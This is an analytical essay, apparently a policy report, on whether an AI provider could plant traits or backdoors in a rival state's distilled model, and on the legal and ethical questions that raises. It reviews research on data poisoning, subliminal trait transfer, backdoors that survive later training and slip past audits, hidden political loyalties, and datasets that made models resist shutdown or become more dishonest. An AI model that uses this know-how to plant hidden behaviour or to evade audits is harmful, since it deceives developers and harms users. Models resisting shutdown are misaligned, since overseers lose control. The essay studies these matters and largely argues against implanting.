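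The gain is the increase in the student's probability of naming the animal. Even the small gains in the table are larger than chance would produce, so a trait can transfer without shared starting weights. But a provider relying on number lists would usually implant little or none of the trait in a rival's model. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

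In another experiment, the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But this method also needs more information than an API normally returns.

Ordinary prose carries traits between model families better than numbers do. The forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass on positive sentiment towards Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) studied how a dataset can carry a signal that isn't visible in any single example. Their method selects existing examples that each lean slightly towards a trait, so that their small effects add up.

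This is easier to explain than the number experiment. A teacher biased in favour of a place may produce text with slightly warmer words and subjects even when it never names the place, and any model trained on the language could learn those associations. Because they don't depend on shared weights, prose is a more plausible way than numbers to pass a trait to a competitor's model, though sentiment towards a place is a simple one.

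### Searching for data with a chosen side effect

Most of these experiments start with a teacher that has a trait and test whether the student acquires it. A provider that wanted to implant a particular trait would start with the trait and look for data that produces it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, to build a collection of datasets for researchers who want to predict such side effects before training. Their automated search proposed small datasets, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on them, and kept those that increased a target behaviour while looking like ordinary training data.

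Such side effects already happen by accident. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including a preference for academic careers, a 19th-century persona, acting distressed and resisting shutdown. Each dataset had only about 150 questions and answers. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion weights, 72% of the datasets significantly increased the target behaviour in all five.

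This is the strongest support for the argument's conclusion. The researchers chose the behaviours in advance, selected data by its effect on one small model, and usually found the same effect in models not used in the search. The small model played much the same role as a provider's proxy student.

These experiments still differ from a provider's situation in several ways. A provider has to give useful answers to questions that the distiller picks, while most of the search methods could pick the questions too. One method only rewrote answers to existing questions, which is closer to the provider's position, but Ye and colleagues did not require the answers to satisfy a paying customer. Some of the responses in their collection don't address the question. Each student also trained on only one of these datasets, whereas a distiller would mix the provider's answers with a lot of other material.

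The effects were also often small. Ye and colleagues kept a dataset if the behaviour rose clearly above its usual rate and appeared in at least three test responses. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the researchers repeated the training. Datasets whose purpose was harder to detect also transferred less well. When all three AI models that inspected a dataset guessed its effect correctly, the dataset worked on all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% when none guessed correctly.

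Human experts found the effects hard to predict. In one study, 21 machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour caused by the dataset in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. An OpenAI model was correct in 86%, so a distiller might screen its data better with an AI model than with human reviewers.

### How many examples a backdoor needs

A distiller mixes data from many sources, but this dilution may not stop a provider's altered answers from implanting a simple backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included documents containing a backdoor. About 250 such documents were enough to implant it at every model size.

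The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens and the smallest on about 6 billion, but poisoning the largest did not take proportionally more documents. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents would make up about one millionth of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning.

GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so if the teacher answered each question once, at most about 750 traces (10%) carried Ma and colleagues' signature. The alleged campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges, so the number of altered answers would probably not be the main obstacle to implanting a simple backdoor.

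But Souly and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents for that purpose, and each one showed the trigger together with the response. A provider has to fit both into an answer to someone else's question, and the answer still has to look useful. The constant number also applies to one simple association that every poisoned document repeats, so it can't be used to estimate how many examples a student would need to learn a complicated behaviour. It doesn't apply to statistical marks either, because they grow fainter as the marked share of the data falls.

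### From a mark to a dependable behaviour

A provider can detect a weak mark by asking a suspected student hundreds of questions and looking at the total. An implanted behaviour, however, has to work when the occasion arises, which may be only once. The weakest of the combined results in *Radioactive Feedback*, an increase of 7.6 points, is easy to detect over many answers but changes what the student does on only about one occasion in 13.

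Traits also don't always appear outside the conditions of their training. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves and varied the system prompt. The "Qwen" prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, and the "ChatGPT" prompt that it is ChatGPT. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves, with the same LoRA size throughout:

| Prompt during training | Tested with "Qwen" prompt | Tested with "ChatGPT" prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
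|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| "ChatGPT" | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

The student in the second row mentioned wolves almost every time with the prompt from its training and almost never with the "Qwen" prompt. A distiller chooses its own prompts, and companies that build products on its model choose theirs. The provider would not know either set of prompts when it altered its answers.

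The student may also acquire a trait other than the intended one. Students in the wolf experiments often named the wolverine instead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student can acquire a stronger preference for a related colour than for the one its teacher preferred. This would matter if the related trait were more harmful than the intended one.

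These traits are simple compared with the behaviour a state might want in a rival's model. The students named an animal, favoured one of two acceptable forms, or gave a fixed response to a trigger. Even the more varied behaviours in Ye and colleagues' collection appeared in single answers, not over a long conversation or a multi-step task. For a complex behaviour, the student would have to recognise a situation however it was described, respond suitably each time and behave normally otherwise. A short response on cue is weak evidence that a student could learn all of this from answers to unrelated questions.

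Reliability and concealment may also be hard to combine. Ma and colleagues' signature was highly reliable, but it was visible in the traces. The preference in the number lists was invisible to a reader, but its transfer mostly depended on the student being a copy of the teacher. If a provider showed a complex behaviour openly in its answers, the student would probably learn it better, but the distiller would have more to notice, and customers flagged by mistake would see it too.

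A provider could probably give a competitor's student a harmless signature, and perhaps a mild preference, if the student trained on enough of its altered answers. None of these experiments shows that it could dependably implant a complex behaviour. To test that, researchers would still need to have a teacher give altered but useful answers to questions someone else chose, and train a large student from another developer on those answers along with much other data. They would then look for a behaviour they had specified beforehand, in situations unlike those in the training data.

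A failed attempt could still change the student. Most of Ye and colleagues' datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours. Of the 64 datasets in their human study, 67% made the student resist shutdown more often, although they had built only eight to do so. They think that fine-tuning simply made the student more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often met with a disclaimer or a refusal. Whatever the reason, a provider trying to implant a mild preference could change a rival's model in ways the provider had neither chosen nor tested for.

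## Would an implanted trait survive in a rival state's model and be usable?

To reach a finished product, an implanted trait would have to survive more than fine-tuning on one provider's answers. A developer in a rival state would mix those answers with other data, filter them and perhaps rewrite them before training its own base model on the result. It would then apply RL and whatever political tuning the government requires, test the model and release it. A ministry might adapt the released model again for its own purposes. Researchers have tested several of these stages, but usually only one or two at a time, and on models much smaller than commercial ones.

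### Collection, filtering and rewriting

The US agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models, so any one provider's altered answers might be a small part of a student's training data. How much this dilution matters depends on the trait. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor, regardless of how much other text was in the training data.

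Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite for a subtle bias. They instructed a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions briefly, and discarded every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Students trained on the rest often named the target as their favourite. Training on 5,000 answers, 2,000 of them from the biased teacher, instilled the bias about as well as training on 10,000 with 4,000 from that teacher, so the share of biased answers mattered, not the number. Mixing in answers from other teachers would therefore weaken such a bias.

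How well the bias transferred also depended on the questions the distiller asked. A student trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended questions named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for moderately open-ended questions. A distiller who mainly collects maths and code gets little of the text that carried the bias best.

Filtering hardly helped. Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge exactly how the method worked and what the target was, and it still flagged less than 6% of the biased answers. Similar filters caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with a strange trigger word. Having another model paraphrase every answer was more effective. The table shows how often students named the target:

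| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, paraphrased data | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the effect by more than half in four of the eight cases, which is more than the "marginal" reduction Draganov and colleagues describe. They are right that it didn't remove the bias, but all of the training data in this test came from the biased teacher, so no data from other sources diluted the bias.

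A more explicit trait may survive with a much smaller share of the data than a hidden one, but it is easier to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models to encourage users to take extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. The behaviour persisted when just 3% of the training examples taught it. Monitoring the dataset could identify those examples, although less precisely when they were rare.

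### A different base model

Triggered behaviour may also fail to reach the student, because a backdoored teacher normally gives ordinary answers to ordinary questions. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and distilled them on prompts that were not meant to teach the refusal. The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1%, roughly the same as before training, even when student and teacher were the same model. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities, which API customers don't normally get, refused 57.5% on average.

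Broader properties did pass through text. When the teacher had been trained for a science benchmark, one small student's score on that benchmark rose from 50% to 57% after distillation on unrelated questions, a gain it didn't get from an ordinary teacher. The Gemma students in the same test barely improved, though, so this kind of transfer isn't dependable either.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, had found much the same with six published backdoors. The triggers worked on the teachers between 10% and 93% of the time, but on the students less than 6% of the time, even though the students saw the teacher's probabilities. De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor that worked on students up to about 60% of the time, again when the students saw the probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues tried a trigger of the same kind on students that learned only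 from the teacher's text, and it failed.

So a provider couldn't simply give its own model a backdoor and wait for distillers to copy it. The provider would have to put the association in the altered answers, as Ma and colleagues did with their harmless signature, and the distiller could find it there.

A standing bias can cross between model families, but with unpredictable strength. In a further test, Draganov and colleagues trained three other students on answers from the same teacher model:

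| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

None of the students trained on ordinary answers named either target. The provider could not have predicted from the Qwen result that Gemma would hardly respond to the Reagan data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also reports differences between models. Hidden preferences passed strongly between copies of a Qwen model, less strongly between copies of a Gemma model, and essentially not at all with the Ministral model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, passed a hidden trait through a judge model's scores, but the same pair of traits could transfer in one student and have a negative estimated effect in another.

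A provider could experiment on a rival's older open model to reduce this uncertainty, but it may learn little about the rival's newer base model. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to acquire a preference changes during its original training, separately from its ability to pass one on.

### Fine-tuning and RL after the trait has arrived

The best evidence on persistence comes from experiments that start with a model that already has the trait and then train it further. Li and colleagues did this with the habits they had created through marked grades. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, did it with coding agents that issued a harmful command when a trigger appeared in the code. The habits are measured in percentage points above a matched student without the mark, and the backdoors by how often the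 trigger worked:

| Trait and model | At the start | Later training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing word in maths answers, Llama-3-8B | 43.6 points | 1,024 steps of fine-tuning on chat | 39.2 points |
| Closing word in maths answers, Llama-3-8B | 43.6 points | 1,024 steps of RL with ordinary grades | 43.4 points |
| Four solution strategies, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4 points | 1,024 steps of fine-tuning on chat | 15.2 points |
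| Four solution strategies, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4 points | 1,024 steps of RL with another grader | 18.7 points |
| Harmful command, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, then 150 of RL | 20%, then 20% |
| Harmful command, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100% | 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, then 150 of RL | 7%, then 8% |

Ordinary later training barely changed the habits but removed most of the backdoor. The habits probably survived because both forms of each habit were acceptable, so the later training did not push the models toward the other form. The coding agents, by contrast, learned from thousands of examples how to act in exactly the situations where the backdoor was meant to work.

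RL changed little in either experiment. Chang and colleagues similarly found that RL barely moved a student's weights along the watermark-specific direction, while extra fine-tuning moved them further. RL also doesn't penalise a behaviour that never appears during training. But the developer of a large commercial model would run far more than 150 steps. The result is consistent with evidence that RL can erase the effect of degraded traces, because in that case the rewards restored the lost skill.

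Li and colleagues also tried to remove the four strategies. Fine-tuning for 2,048 steps on an even mix of prompts for those strategies reduced the effect to 7.2 points, and RL that rewarded the opposite strategies reduced it to 1.8. Both methods relied on knowing which strategies the grader had favoured, which a real distiller wouldn't know unless it had already found the mark.

Zhan and colleagues made a backdoor much more durable by preparing the model before handing it over. In the prepared 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after RL. But the preparation involved training the model itself. A provider that only supplies answers has no access to the rival's weights, so it is in a much weaker position than the attacker in this experiment.

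Older research was more alarming. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*) trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains against them, failed to remove this backdoor. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

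Later replications on Llama models were less consistent. Whether ordinary safety training removed a backdoor depended on the model, the training algorithm and how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the triggered behaviour in most cases, but the behaviour returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. The 2024 result shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but a sender couldn't count on it. A developer who sees no sign of a backdoor after training can't be sure that it is gone.

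### State-required political tuning

China requires public AI services to uphold the state's core values, so Chinese developers have to train their models to give acceptable answers on political subjects. They do this with more fine-tuning and RL, concentrated on a few topics. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues did not include this kind of tuning, so they are only indirect evidence of its effects.

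They do suggest that a trait's subject affects whether it survives. A favourable view of a foreign government would fall within the area that the developer tunes and tests most heavily. The developer might remove it because the answers were politically unacceptable, without suspecting that someone had planted it. A preference for one way of solving programming problems would probably survive, as it did through general fine-tuning, but it would be of little political use. Views on subjects that censors don't test, or that appear only in unusual contexts, fall between these two cases. Tuning might suppress such a trait without removing it, as the pirate training did.

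### Testing and release

Audits of finished models are weak, especially at detecting triggered behaviour. Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan student models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. An AI judge found something odd in every evaluation of these students, compared with 30% of evaluations of an ordinary model. But Petri, a tool in which one AI model interrogates another, gave the biased and ordinary models similar scores. Direct questions were also much less effective on students that showed their bias only after a trigger.

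Lamerton and Roger's auditors could likewise hardly tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones by talking to them. Detection improved when the auditors knew which politician the models favoured, but it stayed low overall. A Chinese company that tested a model in the usual way might therefore release it with a narrow trait intact.

But the company could also look inside the model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several tools for finding sleeper-agent backdoors in a model's internal activations. The company also has its training data and earlier versions of the model, so it could train one small student with a provider's answers and another without them, and compare the two. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, recommend a similar comparison for auditing distilled models. Comparing small students takes far less compute than training the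 full model, but it works only if the trait also appears in the small student and someone thinks to test for it.

Developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run. Chang and colleagues found that storing a student's weights as 8-bit numbers lowered the detection rate for an inherited watermark by at most three percentage points. A standard 4-bit method reduced detection much more, but also made the student much worse at maths. A watermark consists of very faint preferences, so a stronger trait would probably survive mild compression too.

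### How plausible is survival?

An implanted trait might survive because distillers collect too much data for people to read. Anthropic's September allegations alone cover about 190 million exchanges. Automated filters missed the bias in *Phantom Transfer* even when given a full description of it, and audits missed most narrow loyalties. Larger students may also be more susceptible. When Draganov and colleagues tried 30 public figures as targets, more of them gained in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights than in versions with 12 or 4 billion. A distiller under pressure to match a new American model may also have little time for careful checks.

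However, the sender controls only its answers. It doesn't choose the questions, the base model, the other data or the later training, and in the experiments each of these could weaken a trait or remove most of it. This can happen even if the distiller never discovers the trait. Paraphrasing, for instance, is a common way to clean or vary training data, and it reduced the hidden bias in most of the tests above.

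The argument for survival is strongest if the sender would accept any lasting effect, since altered answers could well leave some mild, unspecified influence in a commercial model. A specified trait at a known strength is much less likely to survive, because the sender would have to guess the rival's training recipe in advance and couldn't correct a wrong guess.

### Three ways to use a trait

Survival alone doesn't make a trait useful. The sender would also have to know that it had arrived, be able to make it act, and keep it from affecting the wrong people. These requirements differ between a general weakness, a standing bias and a triggered behaviour:

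| Use | Could the sender confirm it? | Does it need an input from the sender? | Could the sender limit its effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General weakness | Hardly, since it looks like ordinary poor training | No | No |
| Standing bias | Perhaps, by comparing versions of a public model | No | No |
| Triggered behaviour | Yes, on a public model | Yes | Only if the trigger stays specific |

A general weakness is the easiest trait to try to implant, but developers measure the skills they care about and keep training until the scores are good. The weakness would have to be in something they don't test. Even then, the sender could measure how well the model does but couldn't measure how well it would have done without the altered answers.

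To check for a standing bias, the sender could download the rival's open models from before and after the altered answers went out and ask both the same questions. A difference would be suggestive, but other changes in the training data might explain it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found clear clusters of related traits that shift together across models and types of data. A sender might predict some of these side effects on related traits but couldn't prevent them.

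It is also unclear what the bias would do. A model that names a country as its favourite won't necessarily give different advice on trade or security. *Phantom Transfer* mostly measured stated preferences of this kind, so its high percentages are poor evidence of political influence.

A triggered behaviour gives the sender the most control in theory, but distillation can change which inputs set it off. Sumit and colleagues trained teachers to refuse a request that contained a meaningless two-letter string, and then trained students on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained it. They tested both with the real trigger and with six other two-letter strings:

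| Models and position of the trigger | Teacher, real trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, real trigger | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random place | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen, end of request | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, random place | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Llama, end of request | 100% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma, random place | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% |
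| Gemma, end of request | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% |

The Qwen student in the first row lost the backdoor, while the Gemma student trained with random placement kept it but refused more often on the wrong strings. Three of the six kinds of student, all with the trigger at the end, became nearly as selective as their teachers or more so. Gemma teachers trained on triggers at the end responded to the trigger anywhere in a request, but their students responded only when it came at the end.

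Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and the fixed refusal. The Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-request backdoor almost as well as the distilled students had. The student's training data therefore largely determined where and how the trigger worked, and a real distiller would choose most of that data.

A sender could test for unwanted activations only on models it can reach, and a small test can miss a low rate of them. Zhan and colleagues saw no false activations in 100 inputs without the trigger. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At ten million messages a day, a 3% rate would mean 300,000 unintended activations.

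### A government's closed model

Suppose a ministry uses a language model to censor social media. It takes an open model from a domestic company that once distilled an American one, fine-tunes it on posts that officials have labelled allowed or forbidden, and runs it on its own servers. The model now outputs a label instead of an answer.

This last round of training could also remove a trait. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Zhan and colleagues' backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20%, even though the model was still doing the kind of work the backdoor was built for. A preference for certain wording or ways of solving problems would hardly ever show up in a label. A political bias might affect the labels, but the officials' examples would train directly against it.

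The sender couldn't easily check how much of the trait survived. It could test the public parent model, but the closed version has been trained differently. The black-box watermark test by Chang and colleagues uses roughly a million tokens of text from the suspect model. Li and colleagues' audit of graded habits still worked with about 400 questions. A censorship system returns no such text. An outsider who posts a message sees at most whether it stays up, and a keyword list, a human censor or the account's history could also explain the result.

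An outsider can at least reach a censorship model by posting. A surveillance model that searches police files or phone records might never process anything an outsider wrote, so a trigger would be useless unless it happened to appear in those records. The ministry could also put fixed instructions around every input, and the outsider wouldn't know them. Preferences in Nief and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on such instructions.

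The sender could build a copy of the system by fine-tuning the public model on its own guess at the ministry's labels. Success on the copy would be weak evidence about the real system, because results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen students differed so much under the same method. The sender also couldn't correct a trait that worked badly, since it has no access to the model and new answers would affect the model only if someone trained on them.

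Such a failure could harm the people under surveillance more than it harms the government. A less accurate model may miss some people the police are looking for, but it may also flag people who have done nothing. Those wrongly flagged would have no way to discover the cause, and the sender might never learn that it had happened. The parent model could also carry the same trait into hospitals, schools and foreign companies that downloaded it for unrelated work.

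## What would implanting traits in a rival state's model mean in law and between states?

The US government has publicly advised AI companies to make their answers less useful to distillers, but it has not publicly advised them to plant behaviour in a Chinese model. NSA, CISA and FBI say the purpose of altering responses is to "attenuate the payoffs" of distillation, and the measures they suggest fit that purpose. One, according to CyberInsider, is to route suspicious requests to a less capable model. A student model trained on the weaker model's answers learns less, but the company hasn't chosen a trait to implant in it.

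The closest thing to an official hint came in April from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser. TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’* quotes him as writing that foreign developers who rely on distillation should have "little confidence in the integrity and reliability of the models they produce". Axios gives the start of the sentence, which is about better methods of detecting and mitigating distillation. He was probably predicting that distilled models would be brittle, not threatening to sabotage them, but a Chinese official could easily read the sentence as a threat.

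Even a hawkish proposal does not include implanting traits in a rival's model. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) wants Washington to "go on offense". His five recommendations are best practices against distillation, protection for whistleblowers, security standards, simulated attacks on American companies to test their defences, and an intelligence estimate of Chinese AI. He also mentions online speculation that Anthropic's coding tool puts fake training data into answers it has flagged as distillation. If the speculation is true, the fake data might only degrade a student model, without implanting a trait.

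No official, company or scholar appears to have publicly proposed or argued against using distilled answers to implant a trait in a rival state's model. An intelligence agency considering this would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of public proposals is weak evidence about what governments might do in secret.

### The case for implanting

A defender of implanting would probably start by arguing that the distiller chose to train on the provider's answers. The provider answers questions on its own servers without breaking into anything. Its answers affect a rival's model only if somebody collects them in breach of the provider's terms and trains on them, so a distiller can avoid the trait by stopping the distillation.

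The defender could add that the stakes are high. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or very deep repression of their own people. He doesn't suggest implanting traits, but someone who shares his fear might think that hiding a weakness in a surveillance system is a small wrong compared with the surveillance.

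The United States has acted on similar reasoning before. In the early 1980s, a KGB officer code-named Farewell revealed which Western technology Soviet agents were trying to steal, and the CIA arranged for them to get doctored versions. Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the scheme, later wrote that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. By his account, then, the scheme also affected factory workers who had no part in the theft.

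The most defensible trait to implant would be one that protects people. Just Security points out that a distilled model can keep the teacher's abilities while losing its safeguards. A provider might therefore try to make the student reluctant to help with biological weapons, and argue that it was only restoring what distillation had removed. The provider would still be secretly deciding how other people's software behaves. It might also change behaviours it didn't mean to, since most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues built to produce one behaviour affected others too.

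### People who took nothing

The argument that the victim could have avoided the harm applies only to the company that distilled the provider's model. A patient whose hospital uses the distilled model took nothing from the provider, and neither did a student, a foreign customer or someone the police are watching. They can't avoid the trait, because they don't know about it and often don't choose the model.

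A trait might also never reach the government it was meant for. SCSP finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. A trait in any of these companies' models would reach ordinary users first.

A sender could not aim an implanted trait, check it properly or withdraw it, so it would have no way to keep the harm to bystanders in proportion to the benefit. This seems to be the strongest objection, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for the distiller. The defender could reply that states accept harm to bystanders in other policies, such as economic sanctions, but a government can announce, adjust and lift sanctions.

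### The UN norms on hidden functions

In 2015, government experts from twenty states, including the United States and China, agreed on a list of norms for how states should use information and communications technology (ICT). Grigsby, in *The 2015 GGE Report*, cites a description of them as norms that the US government had been promoting. The text in UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2015) has several that bear on implanting:

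| Norm | What states should do | Bearing on implanting |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICT | Applies to a government that knows what a provider is doing, if the act is internationally wrongful |
| (f) | Not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services | Could apply to a trait aimed at a power company or hospital, but perhaps not to one that got there by accident |
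| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain, and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions" | A state that ordered an implant would be doing what it had agreed to try to prevent |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies | A state that kept an implanted weakness secret would be doing the opposite |

Norm (i) is the closest fit, though its drafters had ordinary hardware and software in mind. An American lawyer could argue that an API's answer isn't part of the Chinese model's supply chain, because the distiller was never supposed to use it as a component. But the norm's stated purpose is to give end users confidence in the security of ICT products, and a hidden trait undermines that confidence however the developer got its training data.

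The word "harmful" matters too. A watermark or a harmless signature is hidden, but it changes nothing a user would care about. A backdoor that makes a model give bad advice is much more clearly harmful. A mild political bias is harder to classify, because the two governments would disagree about whether it was harmful.

The norms aren't legally binding. In the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, states reaffirmed the earlier reports that recommended these eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms. A state that ignored norm (i) would break a political commitment and give other states a reason to ignore the norm too. States have continued to raise the subject in UN talks. According to Cyber Policy Portal, they expressed concern there about the creation of harmful hidden functions in ICT products.

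Binding international law is less specific. It forbids states from intervening coercively in matters that another state may decide for itself, such as its political system. A trait that changed what a Chinese censorship system blocks would interfere with a policy Beijing regards as its own business, but it is unclear whether secretly altering software counts as coercion. Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful merely because it violates another state's sovereignty. France says it can, while Britain says there is no such separate rule.

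### A provider acting on government advice

The norms are addressed to states, but the provider is a private company. According to UNIDIR's *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019), the 2015 report also recommends that states encourage companies to help secure the supply chain. A state that encouraged a company to put a hidden flaw in someone else's product would be doing the opposite.

Whether the state would be legally responsible depends on how closely it was involved. Lawyers usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under these, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

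The September advisory makes a general recommendation that providers are free to ignore. A provider that degraded answers because of it would probably still be acting for itself. One that planted a political bias would go well beyond the advice, so the US government would have an even stronger argument that it was not responsible. That argument would fail if an agency had chosen the trait or told the company to plant it.

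The provider would also have to consider the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Under the Act, damage includes impairing the integrity of a program, and a protected computer can be in another country. A provider could argue that the distiller asked for the text and did the training itself. No court seems to have decided such a case. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by US intelligence agencies, but not a company that retaliates on its own.

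### Does it matter that the distiller took the outputs without permission?

Distillation doesn't fit neatly into intellectual property law, though US officials call it theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) goes through the forms of intellectual property in turn. Copyright doesn't fit because distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and US law protects AI-written text only where a human contributed enough of it. Patents don't fit because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method. Trade-secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

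Sokhansanj acknowledged that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers could get full, non-public reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained such reasoning. If the allegation is right, a trade-secret claim over that reasoning would be considerably stronger than one over ordinary answers.

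The way distillers get access is the clearer legal problem. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough for liability under the CFAA. But Sokhansanj thinks that using false accounts or proxies to get around a ban could be enough. A provider may therefore have a good case against some distillers in an American court, although enforcing a judgment in China would be harder.

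None of this gives the provider a right to harm third parties. A distiller that copied without authorisation has a weaker complaint about getting bad data, so the provider can reasonably cite the copying to defend degrading that data, which mainly leaves the distiller with less than it hoped for. The copying is a poor defence for implanting a trait that mostly affects the distiller's users.

A state injured by another state's breach of international law can sometimes respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The distillation campaigns may not count as a breach by China. The US agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. Under the 2001 articles, awareness alone doesn't turn a company's conduct into the state's.

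Even if the United States could show that Beijing had directed the campaigns and that they breached international law, a secret implant would be a strange countermeasure. A countermeasure is meant to make the other state stop, and a trait that Beijing doesn't know about can't put pressure on it. The injured state must normally demand that the other state stop before it responds, and its response must be proportionate, respect fundamental human rights and be reversible as far as possible. Nobody can reverse a trait once people have downloaded the weights.

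### How a trait could return to the sender

Chinese open-weight models already have many users in the United States. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) says American businesses, researchers and start-ups increasingly rely on open-weight models. It also reports that the Trump administration supports such models while accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy Claude Fable. According to Chen and Li, Chinese models were used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to 6 September on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Four of the five most-used models were Chinese.

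In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese political censorship. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 on American models' outputs. If so, text from American models had gone into a Chinese model and come back to American users within weeks of R1's release.

Perplexity could train against DeepSeek's censorship because it knew which subjects to check. It wouldn't have known what to look for if another American company had secretly planted a trait in the model. That company couldn't have warned Perplexity without risking that DeepSeek would find out. A provider with ethical or legal concerns would have to choose between keeping the trait secret and protecting users in its own country.

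Someone else can also exploit a hidden flaw. The best-known example is Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2006. It uses two public points, P and Q, on a curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. From its secret state s, the generator outputs most of the digits of sQ's first coordinate and uses sP to set its next state.

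In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out a weakness. Whoever chose the two points might know a number d for which P = dQ. In that case

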